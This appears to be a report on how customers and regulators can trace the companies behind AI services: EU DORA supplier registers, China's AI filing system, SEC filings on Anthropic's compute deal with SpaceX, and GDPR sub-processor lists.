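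The data can also go out of date. Firms must review their registers regularly and correct mistakes promptly, but supervisors collect the registers only once a year. If an AI developer began using a new host in the spring, the change might not appear in the supervisors' data until the following year, by which time the developer could have moved again.

### Who may read it

The bank's national supervisor can demand all or part of the register under Article 28(3). The bank must also report to the supervisor on its new contracts at least once a year, and tell it in good time about planned contracts that would support critical or important functions. The national supervisors pass the registers to the European Supervisory Authorities.

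The public has no right to see these registers. A person who applies to the Lisbon bank for a loan cannot use the register to find out that an AI model will read the application, or whose machines the model will run on. Another bank considering the same program cannot look up its subcontractors, so it would have to ask the vendor the same questions again.

The registers contain prices, and a map of which banks depend on which suppliers would be useful to anyone planning an attack, so there are reasons to keep them secret. These reasons are weaker for the name of an AI developer, which many software vendors readily advertise, than for the location of a data centre or the lack of an exit plan. DORA treats the register as a whole, without the separate public and confidential parts that McKernon and colleagues proposed for models.

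### The 19 critical suppliers

The public can see one product of the registers. On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities published a list of suppliers that they consider critical to the EU's financial system. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities first collected the registers, then worked with national supervisors to assess how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that looked critical could object before the authorities made a final decision.

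ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies:

- cloud and computing companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle
- data-centre companies: Equinix and InterXion
- telecoms companies: Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- IT services companies: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- suppliers of financial data and business software: Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk, and SAP.

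The list includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or the French developer Mistral. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft are on it and do develop models, but no reasons are given for including each company, and their ordinary cloud and software businesses would be enough to explain it. The list also includes no neoclouds or chip makers.

European finance may still depend on AI developers despite their absence from the published list. In 2025, banks may have been using AI mostly for work they did not consider critical, in which case developers behind a software vendor would not have appeared in the registers. Banks may also have bought models through a cloud account, which would have put Amazon or Microsoft at rank 1. Or the developers may have appeared in the registers, but the authorities may have thought them fairly easy to replace.

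Equinix and InterXion both run data centres, so their place on the list shows that a company quite close to the bottom of the supply chain can appear in the registers and count as critical. However, banks also rent data-centre space for their own machines, so the two companies may have qualified as direct suppliers. Their inclusion therefore does not prove that banks are good at identifying the data-centre operators behind their cloud services.

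The list does not seem to have changed since. ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026), a 2 September article based on company statements, still gives the number as 19. In November 2026, Libnanews' *Banks* mentioned only the first list. The European Commission describes designation as an annual process, so a second list may follow.

T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, has already used the list as advertising. The ECO article presents the designation as recognition of the group's technological capabilities and confirmation that it is a trusted partner for banks. But the authorities had assessed how much damage a failure at Deutsche Telekom could do, not the quality of its services. A supplier could be listed because banks find it hard to leave. If AI developers are added to the list, their customers may well mistake the designation for approval,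 as buyers could with an entry in a model registry.

### What supervisors do with the list

Once a supplier is designated as critical, a lead European authority can examine how it manages its risks and make recommendations to it. Libnanews reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, will tell the banks concerned about the risks that these recommendations identify. This is one of the few ways in which customers receive information from official oversight. The banks remain responsible for their own services if something goes wrong, even if the authority has examined the supplier.

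The authorities can also trace a critical supplier's subcontractors through the supplier itself. The supplier fills in a separate template, reproduced by Springlex, with each subcontractor's name, identification code and contact details, and it should know its subcontractors better than a bank does. If a bank uses an AI model through Amazon, this could reveal companies that the bank failed to identify. It wouldn't help with the Lisbon bank's loan program if the vendor, the developer and the neocloud were all too small to be critical.

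The ECB has made these dependencies a priority for 2027 to 2029. According to Libnanews, the ECB plans a targeted review of how far banks rely on cloud companies and whether they could maintain or restore critical functions without a particular supplier. It will also keep inspecting how banks manage their suppliers. Inspectors can ask to see the contracts and question the people who signed them, which should catch some omissions that automatic checks miss.

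A related register, which covers suppliers of services other than ICT, is also growing. The European Banking Authority published guidelines on these suppliers on 18 September 2026. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* notes that the guidelines encourage firms to align this register with the DORA register and perhaps combine the two. A combined register would cover more of a bank's own suppliers, but it might get no closer to covering the landlord of an AI company's data centre, who contracts with the neocloud, not the bank.

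### China's public list of AI services

China registers AI services rather than supply contracts. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The wording is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices.

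In a January 2025 notice, the CAC distinguished between services that go through a full filing and applications that use a model someone else has already filed. An application that calls such a model directly, for instance through an API, can register with the local office. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year. Local offices registered another 105 applications in the same year. These totals are almost two years old.

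The CAC publishes the name of each filed service, the company that filed it and the province it comes from. The same notice requires providers to show users the name of the filed model an application uses, together with the filing number or the application's own registration number, in a prominent place or on the product page.

Suppose a travel company in Shanghai adds a chatbot to its app, built on a model from Alibaba. The company registers the chatbot with the Shanghai office and displays the model's name and the registration number in the app. A customer can then look up the model on the public list and see that it comes from Alibaba, without needing a contract with Alibaba or help from the travel company's lawyers.

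The customer learns about only one step in the chain, though, because the display duty does not cover the company that runs the model, the cloud it runs on or the owner of the data centre. If the travel company switched hosts but kept the same model, the app would not have to show her anything different.

The Chinese system also leaves out many business uses, because the Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a bank in Shanghai used the Lisbon bank's loan program, and only staff could see the model's answers, the program would probably need no filing. Yet DORA would require the longest chain for this kind of program.

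Chinese officials also check different things. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers had to examine samples of their training data, build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and test the model's answers on at least 1,000 of them drawn at random. The tests mainly concern what the model might output, including political content that the government forbids. The authorities may learn a good deal about a model from these tests before its launch, but not where it runs afterwards. A number in an app also does not prove that the app still calls the model with that number.

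A public register makes some kinds of cheating riskier, because anyone can notice that an app displays no number, or a number that belongs to a different model, and a competitor has good reason to report it. If the Lisbon bank leaves the AI developer out of its register, only a supervisor can notice, and the supervisor has thousands of other registers to read.

A supervisor could therefore use the DORA register to trace the chain from the bank to the landlord without learning which model is involved. The Chinese display shows every user which model they are using, but nothing about the companies behind it. Joining the two kinds of record would be technically easy, since a bank could enter a model's public number in its register next to the developer's code. However, the European Union has no such number, and even if it did, the loan applicant in Lisbon would see it only if the bank displayed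 it.

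## What stock-market filings reveal about compute contracts

Only supervisors can read the DORA registers, but anyone can read the filings that companies make when they sell shares in the United States. These filings exist to inform investors, so they describe a compute contract only if it matters to the company's finances, as the largest AI contracts usually do. Sometimes both the buyer and the seller have to describe the same deal, so readers can compare their accounts.

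### What companies must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, usually on a form called an S-1. The form contains the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks. Once its shares are trading, the company files quarterly and annual reports, and a "current report" within four business days of certain important events.

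A company may give a compute contract's price and length in its prospectus, or warn under risk factors that the other side can cancel. It must disclose when one customer brings in more than a tenth of its revenue, but it may leave out the customer's name. It may also have to file a current report when it signs, changes or ends an important contract.

Readers learn most from the contract itself, which companies sometimes have to attach as an exhibit. Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, covers material contracts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. The rule exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, which for a cloud company would normally include renting out computers. Securities Lawyer 101's *Form 10-K Exhibits* lists several exceptions to this exemption. A company must file even an ordinary contract if it is material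 and the company substantially depends on it, or if the other party is a director, an officer or a shareholder named in the report. The shareholder exception might apply to Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google, which both own shares in it.

Companies can redact parts of the contracts they file. To do so, they once had to believe that publishing the information would harm them competitively, but the SEC dropped that test in 2020. Troutman's *SEC Eliminates “Competitive Harm” Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* (2020) explains that the information must now be immaterial and of a kind that the company actually keeps private. Companies must note the redactions in the list of exhibits and on the contract's first page, according to Zachary and Wildstone (2019).

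The federal regulation *17 CFR § 229.601* (2023) also lets companies leave attachments out of the contracts they file if the attachments contain nothing important to investors. A compute contract's list of sites or security requirements could well be in an attachment, so a customer might learn little about them even from a contract on file.

### The SpaceX deal in three documents

SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, and each described the compute deal between them to investors. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings with Anthropic's first announcement. The table shows how the terms changed.

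| | Anthropic's announcement, 6 May | SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | Anthropic's S-1, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | All of Colossus 1: over 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II | Nvidia-based computing, with full delivery expected in December 2026 |
| Full monthly price | Not given | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
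| Total | Not given | About $45 billion if the deal runs to the end | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End | Not given | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| When either side may first give notice | Not given | After three months, so about August 2026 | January 2027 under one agreement, March 2027 under another |
| Length of notice | Not given | 90 days | 90 days |

The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors discloses that it uses Claude, Anthropic's own model, in its research, but other accounts give the same main terms. Willison quotes the same monthly price from SpaceX's first public prospectus, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports the same price, ceiling and notice terms from Anthropic's S-1.

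The exit terms had changed once by June. The 20 May version, which Willison quotes, let either company leave at any time on 90 days' notice. Eight days later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the deal a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice "thereafter". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that on 1 June SpaceX added an initial period of three months before either company could give notice. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, which fits Musk's figure unless he meant that the notice would begin only after the 180 days.

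From the start, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that the $45 billion contract had a 90-day exit. It left out an initial period that made the deal slightly firmer than it looked. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* nevertheless argued that Musk had revealed the contract to be a six-month rental, and that investors who had read only the prospectus would have been misled.

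By October the monthly price had risen to about two and a half times its earlier level. According to Infobae, Reuters found a total of $84.5 billion in Anthropic's confidential draft in September, so the ceiling rose by another $36 billion, to $120.5 billion, within weeks. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that payments would not reach that amount until the second half of 2029. Either the agreements now run past May 2029, or Anthropic set the ceiling well above what it expects to pay.

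Readers can still disagree about when the deal could end. Cape Fear Advisors says the two agreements could end as early as the beginning of April and the end of May 2027, while Infobae says the end of April and the end of June. Anthropic named only the months in which the initial periods end, and Cape Fear Advisors seems to have counted from the start of those months and Infobae from the end.

Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November but kept these terms. The next day, an unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting circulated on X, claiming that the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. By 17 November, Infobae had found no report that either company had given notice.

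### SpaceX's reasons for not filing the contracts

On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic as an exhibit. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it had signed the agreements in the ordinary course of business and did not substantially depend on them. It said that if they ended, it could easily rent the capacity to others, because advanced AI computing was scarce, or use it for its own models. It also said that a contract either side could leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

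The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter argued in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX could not treat the contracts as central when selling shares and as ordinary when changing them. The June price came to about $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

Under the exhibit rule, a contract can possibly matter a great deal to investors even if the company could replace it. SpaceX had some evidence that it could replace such a contract, since on 5 June it signed a deal to rent about 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October.

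The argument is weaker than it was in June. Since the October changes, neither side can give notice until early 2027, and the amount SpaceX would have to replace is much larger. Evercore ISI analyst Kutgun Maral, cited in the finanzen.net article *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, calculates that the full fee would make up 25% to 28% of the revenue SpaceX forecasts for the first quarter of 2027. SpaceX might find another tenant for that much computing power, but perhaps not quickly or at the same price.

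The SEC published the letters on 13 July, 31 days after SpaceX went public, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*. People who bought shares in the offering could not read SpaceX's reasons beforehand.

Leaving a contract unfiled also makes later changes harder to follow. A company that has attached a contract to a quarterly or annual report must generally also file any amendments to that contract. In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected any material change to the Anthropic deal to lead to at least a current report. SpaceX filed ten current reports between its prospectus and the end of October, but only one announced a new or amended material agreement, its merger with Cursor, a maker of coding software. Presumably SpaceX regarded the changes to the Anthropic deal as ordinary business too.

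### Identifying Customer B

After June, SpaceX stopped naming Anthropic in its filings. In August it told investors that customers of its cloud services could generally leave on 90 days' notice after "a number of months". That wording would cover both the old terms and the new ones. SpaceX also disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" had provided 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter. That share rose to 34.5% in the third quarter.

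Readers could work out who this probably was:

1. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter was $14.575 billion, so Customer B paid about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month.
2. This is more than the $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's prospectus and less than the $3.1 billion in Anthropic's S-1, as one would expect if SpaceX was still adding capacity for Anthropic.
3. Google's contract was too small. Even at the full price, which started only in October, Google would have paid $2.76 billion in a quarter.

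Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic. Its only source was a person familiar with the matter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

Anthropic's own accounts also suggest that it is Customer B. Anthropic disclosed in an amendment of 2 November that it had used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. That is almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX. The match could partly be chance, because Anthropic may have had other short-term suppliers and the two companies may not record payments at the same time. Still, the match, the Bloomberg report and the arithmetic together leave little doubt that Customer B is Anthropic.

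SpaceX's filings alone showed that one customer was paying far more than before, but not who it was or how long it was committed to stay. Some press reports still used the old terms in November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* combined Customer B's share of third-quarter revenue with the June price of $1.25 billion a month, two weeks after Anthropic had published the higher price. The two figures are inconsistent, because three months at the June price come to only $3.75 billion, or about 26% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter.

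### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Anthropic names many of its suppliers in its S-1. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reported that Anthropic had committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". It had also agreed to spend up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can mostly be cancelled only if the other side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae, while the deal with SpaceX is much looser.

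Adding up all the contracts was difficult at first because Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public version of 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November. Before then, journalists had published several totals based on descriptions of individual contracts and a leaked draft. CoinGape's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute* reported one of these, and Infobae cited another from Fortune. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gave the first official total, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported the total from the 10 November amendment.

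| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years | The Wall Street Journal, in thezvi |
| At least $518 billion | AI infrastructure, in September's confidential draft | CoinGape |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Future compute and infrastructure | Fortune, in Infobae |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, as of the 2 November amendment | Rijo |
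| $900.9 billion | The same, as of the 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

The lower figures cover less. The Journal counted only cloud agreements, whereas the official total includes leases. CoinGape put Anthropic's Broadcom-related equipment leases alone at $161.2 billion. The September estimate covered a decade, but some commitments in the November total run until 2045, so Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) calls a direct comparison imprecise.

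Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total commitments, of every kind, before the end of 2030, a period of about four years. This is easy to confuse with the Journal's figure for cloud agreements, which is almost the same but covers only that kind of commitment, for up to ten years.

Anthropic may pay less or more than the official total of $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that comes from arrangements that a party can end or that depend on conditions, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. Without them, the total would be about $682 billion. Anthropic also estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price, which the total excludes, according to the National Law Review. If it paid for everything, the bill would exceed $1 trillion.

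### Reading the suppliers' filings

Before Anthropic published anything, outsiders had to rely on other companies' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that mentioned Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none by Anthropic. Most came from investment funds that held its shares, but some were from its suppliers.

How much a supplier disclosed had little to do with the size of the contract. TeraWulf, a fairly small data-centre company, disclosed that Anthropic had leased about 401 megawatts at Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years. Google and Amazon had much larger contracts with Anthropic but included them in company-wide totals. Each company decides what is important to its own investors, and a contract that transforms a small supplier's finances may be minor for Google. A public record built from such filings can therefore miss the suppliers on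 which Anthropic's customers depend most.

Companies also name a partner in an announcement but leave it out of their filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind the chips it helped finance for Anthropic. It named Anthropic in a press release but called the beneficiary "a customer" in its filing. CoreWeave, a neocloud, announced a contract with Anthropic that the press valued at $6.8 billion, yet Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings up to July.

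Readers can fill some of these gaps by matching the dates, sites and amounts in both parties' documents. They can also compare a company's drafts with the published version. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that an early draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX later deleted the figure. The reasons for such changes are harder to determine. The National Law Review suggested that SpaceX might have expanded its description of the Anthropic deal because the SEC asked for more, the deal changed, or SpaceX voluntarily chose to disclose more.

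Comparing two filings works only if both parties file and at least one gives enough detail to identify the deal. A single confidential lease can leave a gap in the chain, as with Hut 8's unnamed tenant. A match is also weak evidence that the supplier has delivered the machines, because both companies may only be describing the same contract. Payments are better evidence. If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX must have delivered enough to charge Anthropic about $5 billion in three months.

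### What customers still cannot find out

Some Claude users noticed the deal quickly. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, Anthropic said it would use the new capacity for Pro and Max subscribers, and it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. Tom Brown of Anthropic wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", as quoted in Techopedia. SpaceX's machines have therefore very probably processed some customers' requests.

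A hospital that uses Claude through a software vendor could not tell from the filings whether its requests ran on SpaceX's machines, or whether they used the older chips in Colossus 1 or the newer ones in Colossus II. It also could not tell whether SpaceX's staff could reach the machines, or what keeps one company's data apart from the other's. The price and notice period do not answer these questions, though the contract itself might.

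Knowing that Anthropic rents from a particular cloud company would not establish whose hardware runs Claude. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and also rents GPUs from SpaceX. It is not publicly known whether any of those GPUs run Claude.

The filings are more useful to customers who worry about losing the service. SpaceX could take back some of its capacity from about April 2027, and Musk has said it "might need it back". Anthropic might then have to lower its usage limits again, unless its other data centres had opened by then. SpaceX would have to notify Anthropic, but neither company would necessarily have to tell Anthropic's customers. A business whose contract with a Claude vendor comes up for renewal in early 2027 could ask the vendor what would happen to its service if SpaceX took the capacity back.

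## What customers are told about their AI suppliers

Companies write stock-market filings for investors. Separately, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a business that enters personal data into an AI service the right to learn about the suppliers that handle that data. The right does not cover suppliers that don't handle the data, even if they provide a great deal of computing power.

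### The duty to name sub-processors

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller. A company that handles the data for it is a processor, and a company that the processor brings in to help is a sub-processor. If a hospital buys a program that summarises patients' notes, the hospital is the controller and the software vendor is its processor. The AI developer whose model reads the notes is a sub-processor, and the cloud company that runs the model for the developer usually is too.

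Under Article 28, the vendor needs the hospital's written authorisation, either for each company or in general, before it brings in a sub-processor. Under a general authorisation, the vendor must tell the hospital about any company it intends to add or replace, so that the hospital can object. The vendor must also put the same data-protection duties into its contract with the sub-processor, and it remains liable to the hospital if the sub-processor fails to meet them. These rules apply again when the developer hires a cloud company.

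Article 28 does not set a notice period or specify what happens if the hospital objects and the vendor goes ahead anyway. Both are left to the contract, which the vendor normally writes.

The article is also unclear about how far down the chain the hospital must look. The Danish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities agree on how to apply the law, about this. In *Opinion 22/2024*, the Board answered that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, whatever the risk. Processors should provide this information unprompted and keep it up to date. In one way this covers more than the DORA register, because it would include even the program that drafts a bank's staff newsletter if that program handled personal data.

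The Board was less demanding about checks. The hospital must verify that the companies in the chain offer sufficient guarantees, but how thoroughly depends on the risk. It may rely on what the vendor tells it, and should ask further questions if the answers look incomplete or wrong. It does not have to collect every contract between the vendor and its sub-processors. For patients' notes, an authority would presumably expect the hospital to do more than read a list of the companies involved.

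### Four companies' lists and terms

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the part of its business contract that covers personal data, gives Anthropic general authorisation to use sub-processors and links to a web page that lists them. Companies tend to overwrite such pages when their suppliers change, so older versions survive mainly in archives. One archive, ConductAtlas (2026), saved Anthropic's list on 9 and 21 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) last updated its list on 9 July.

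Microsoft keeps its full list of subprocessors on a separate portal but describes the AI developers behind Copilot, its office assistant, on public help pages. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) notified customers about one of these developers, OpenAI. The Google row in the table comes from Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors* (2025), which covers only one product, not Google's whole cloud business.

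| Company | Hosts or model operators | Places | Purpose | Notice of changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Google Cloud, Amazon, Microsoft Azure; also Palantir's federal cloud for the government product | "Worldwide"; United States for Palantir | Cloud infrastructure | "Reasonable notice", with no number of days | 15 days to object, then talks in good faith |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon, Cerebras | By country, from 23 for Microsoft to one for Amazon | Cloud infrastructure | Through a sign-up form; no period in the list | None in the list |
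| Microsoft, for Copilot in 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, without their hosts | Anthropic outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary; OpenAI inside it | Running AI models | 30 days before Claude came on by default, 15 days for OpenAI | An administrator can switch the models off |
| Google, for Big Sur AI in November 2025 | Google Cloud and Amazon for hosting; OpenAI and Azure for running models | None given | Hosting; model inference | None in the list | None in the list |

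OpenAI's list is the most useful of these to a customer who cares about location. It shows, for example, that CoreWeave may process data in Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names CoreWeave, a neocloud, and Cerebras, a chip maker that runs its own machines for customers, which shows that a developer can publish the names of its smaller hosts. However, OpenAI gives the same six hosts for its API and for all three versions of ChatGPT sold to organisations, so a customer can see where its data might go but not which host handled a particular request.

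Anthropic's "Worldwide" is vaguer. Anthropic adds on a help page that it may send requests to the United States, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia, and that it stores data in the United States. Developers who use its API and some large business customers can choose where their requests go.

If Anthropic wanted to add a neocloud as a sub-processor, it would have to give the hospital's software vendor reasonable notice before the neocloud received any personal data. The vendor would then have 15 days to object in writing, and only on reasonable privacy or security grounds. A concern that the neocloud was unreliable or might go bankrupt would not be a valid ground under this clause. If the vendor did nothing, it would count as having agreed. If it objected, Anthropic and the vendor would have to look for a solution in good faith, but the clause gives the vendor no right to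 cancel the contract if they fail to find one.

The contract also lets customers ask for reports from Anthropic's yearly outside audits. They can audit Anthropic themselves too, usually at their own expense and no more than once in 12 months. But these audits cover Anthropic's controls, not those of Amazon or Google. Anthropic promises to hold its sub-processors to duties "substantially as protective" as its own and accepts liability for what they do, so customers mostly have to trust Anthropic to supervise them.

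### Whether Anthropic listed SpaceX

Anthropic's list of suppliers has grown with its business. In July 2024, its *Subprocessor List* named only Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. It left out Amazon, which was already supplying Anthropic with computing power. In *Anthropic Subprocessor Changes*, the Hacker News user tencentshill quoted a notice of 26 March 2026 in which Anthropic added Azure for all its products.

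SpaceX does not appear in any of the copies of Anthropic's subprocessor list from the months after the two companies announced their deal on 6 May. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a snapshot of 10 June, has 18 entries, none of them SpaceX or a neocloud. The July copies have 20, with the addition of Persona and Yoti, which check users' identities. ConductAtlas's 15 October summary of the list still gives only Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main cloud hosts, but it is weaker evidence than the copies because an AI model wrote it and no person read it.

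The omission is surprising, because Anthropic had said that it was running Claude for users on SpaceX's machines. There are several possible explanations.

Anthropic said the new capacity would benefit Pro and Max subscribers, who are mostly individuals. If Anthropic decides for itself how to use their data, it is the controller, and Article 28 doesn't entitle subscribers to notice of new suppliers. But that probably isn't why Anthropic left SpaceX off its list, since the list includes Persona and Yoti solely for Free, Pro and Max users.

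SpaceX may instead supply the building, the electricity and the chips, while Anthropic runs the software and prevents SpaceX's staff from accessing the data. Anthropic could then argue that SpaceX does not process personal data. Encryption alone would probably not be enough to support that argument. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020* give the example of a hosting company that only stores encrypted data and still counts as a processor.

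Anthropic might also keep business customers' requests off SpaceX's machines, or the list might have been incomplete. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right. A customer who wants to know would do better to ask Anthropic about SpaceX by name than to ask for its sub-processors, because a truthful answer about sub-processors could leave SpaceX out.

Fluidstack is also missing from the July list. When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal, it mentioned a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack alongside its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all listed. Lambda's absence is easier to explain, since the Texas site was not due to open until 2027.

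### Claude in Microsoft's products

Microsoft began offering Claude in Copilot on 24 September 2025. At first, Microsoft (2025) told customers that Anthropic's models ran outside its own environments and under Anthropic's terms, so an organisation that switched Claude on was in effect taking on a second supplier. Two days later, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) warned that Claude ran on Amazon's cloud and that customers would lose many of the protections they had with OpenAI's models. It also quoted Microsoft's statement, on a help page, that its audit controls did not cover the data.

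Anthropic became Microsoft's sub-processor for Copilot products that use Claude on 7 January 2026. Microsoft says its own product terms and data-protection contract have applied to Claude in Copilot since then.

The new contract did not require anyone to move the machines. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026), last updated in June, reported that data still went from Azure to Anthropic's servers at Amazon or Google, mainly in the United States. Microsoft's help page on Anthropic does not name these hosts. Anthropic had added Azure to its own list by June, so some Copilot requests may run on Azure, but neither that list nor Microsoft's page confirms this.

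Claude was on by default for most business customers, but off by default in the EU, the United Kingdom and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), because Anthropic's processing falls outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Microsoft also describes a later, separate setting for Claude in Excel, PowerPoint and Word, which is on by default for European organisations whose Microsoft accounts date from after 25 March 2026. Microsoft adds that Claude is unavailable unless the organisation has enabled Anthropic as a sub-processor. An administrator who wanted to keep data in Europe would therefore have to check both settings.

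In July 2026, OpenAI also became a sub-processor for Copilot. Microsoft had long run OpenAI's models on its own Azure machines. For models it hosts, Microsoft promises that data does not leave the company and says that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. OpenAI now also runs some models for Copilot, beginning with GPT-5.6, which Microsoft planned to offer from Azure too, so the same model can reach a Copilot user through either company. Only the version that OpenAI runs could involve hosts such as CoreWeave, and it is not public whether it does for Copilot.

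Users may struggle to tell which model they are using or who runs it. Directions on Microsoft (2026) found it unclear how Copilot's menu would distinguish models run by OpenAI from those on Azure. Microsoft promised an on-screen notice when the main Copilot app uses Claude, similar to the one Chinese rules require, but Berry found it was not always clear which model some features used.

Microsoft's switch is a more practical remedy than Anthropic's right to object, because the customer can use it at once and without giving a reason. But turning Claude off also disables Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks for the user, and the AI features in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The arrangement also favours customers who follow Microsoft's announcements closely. Microsoft announced the OpenAI setting on 9 July and turned it on automatically on 24 July for eligible organisations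 that had not opted out, so an administrator who was away for those two weeks could easily have missed the change.

### Following one vendor's list

Most businesses meet these models in software from smaller companies. Sentry, for example, sells a service that helps programmers find errors in their code. A customer who wanted to trace the suppliers behind its AI features would have to proceed as follows:

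1. Open Sentry's *Subprocessors*, which lists Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States for "AI/ML services". It does not give their models or hosts.
2. Open Anthropic's list, which gives Google, Amazon and Microsoft as hosts worldwide, and OpenAI's, which gives six hosts and their countries.
3. Open each cloud company's own list to find the companies that help it handle the data.

By the second step, the customer has up to seven possible hosts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft appear on both developers' lists, OpenAI adds CoreWeave, Oracle and Cerebras, and the seventh is Palantir's government cloud. An ordinary customer can rule out Palantir, which leaves six. The lists don't show which of these serve Sentry.

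The listed locations also differ. Sentry lists the United States for Anthropic, while Anthropic lists "Worldwide" for its hosts. Both entries could be correct, since Sentry may have told Anthropic to keep its requests in the United States. A customer who chooses to store data with Sentry in Europe should still ask where the AI model runs, because it may run elsewhere.

The chain also contains a loop, because Anthropic and Sentry list each other as suppliers. Anthropic lists Sentry, under its legal name Functional Software, for handling errors and user support. A customer's data does not necessarily travel in a circle, so the lists cannot be used to trace where data actually goes. The content-management company Sanity lists both Anthropic and Sentry in its *Third-party Subprocessors* (2026), so a Sanity customer that wanted to avoid Anthropic would have to ask about both the direct route and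 the one through Sentry.

Some vendors give customers more information. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, marks Anthropic and OpenAI as "Optional: AI feature" in its *List of Subprocessors*, so customers can see that they could avoid both by leaving the AI features off. It gives Amazon and Google the same label in addition to listing them as ordinary cloud hosts, but readers cannot tell whether those two run their own models for Grafana Labs or another company's.

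Customers can easily miss changes further down the supply chain. Sentry offers a feed that alerts customers when its list of suppliers changes. But if Anthropic, which is already on that list, added a host, the list might not change. Sentry's customers would then hear of the new host only if Sentry passed on Anthropic's notice or they subscribed to Anthropic's news themselves.

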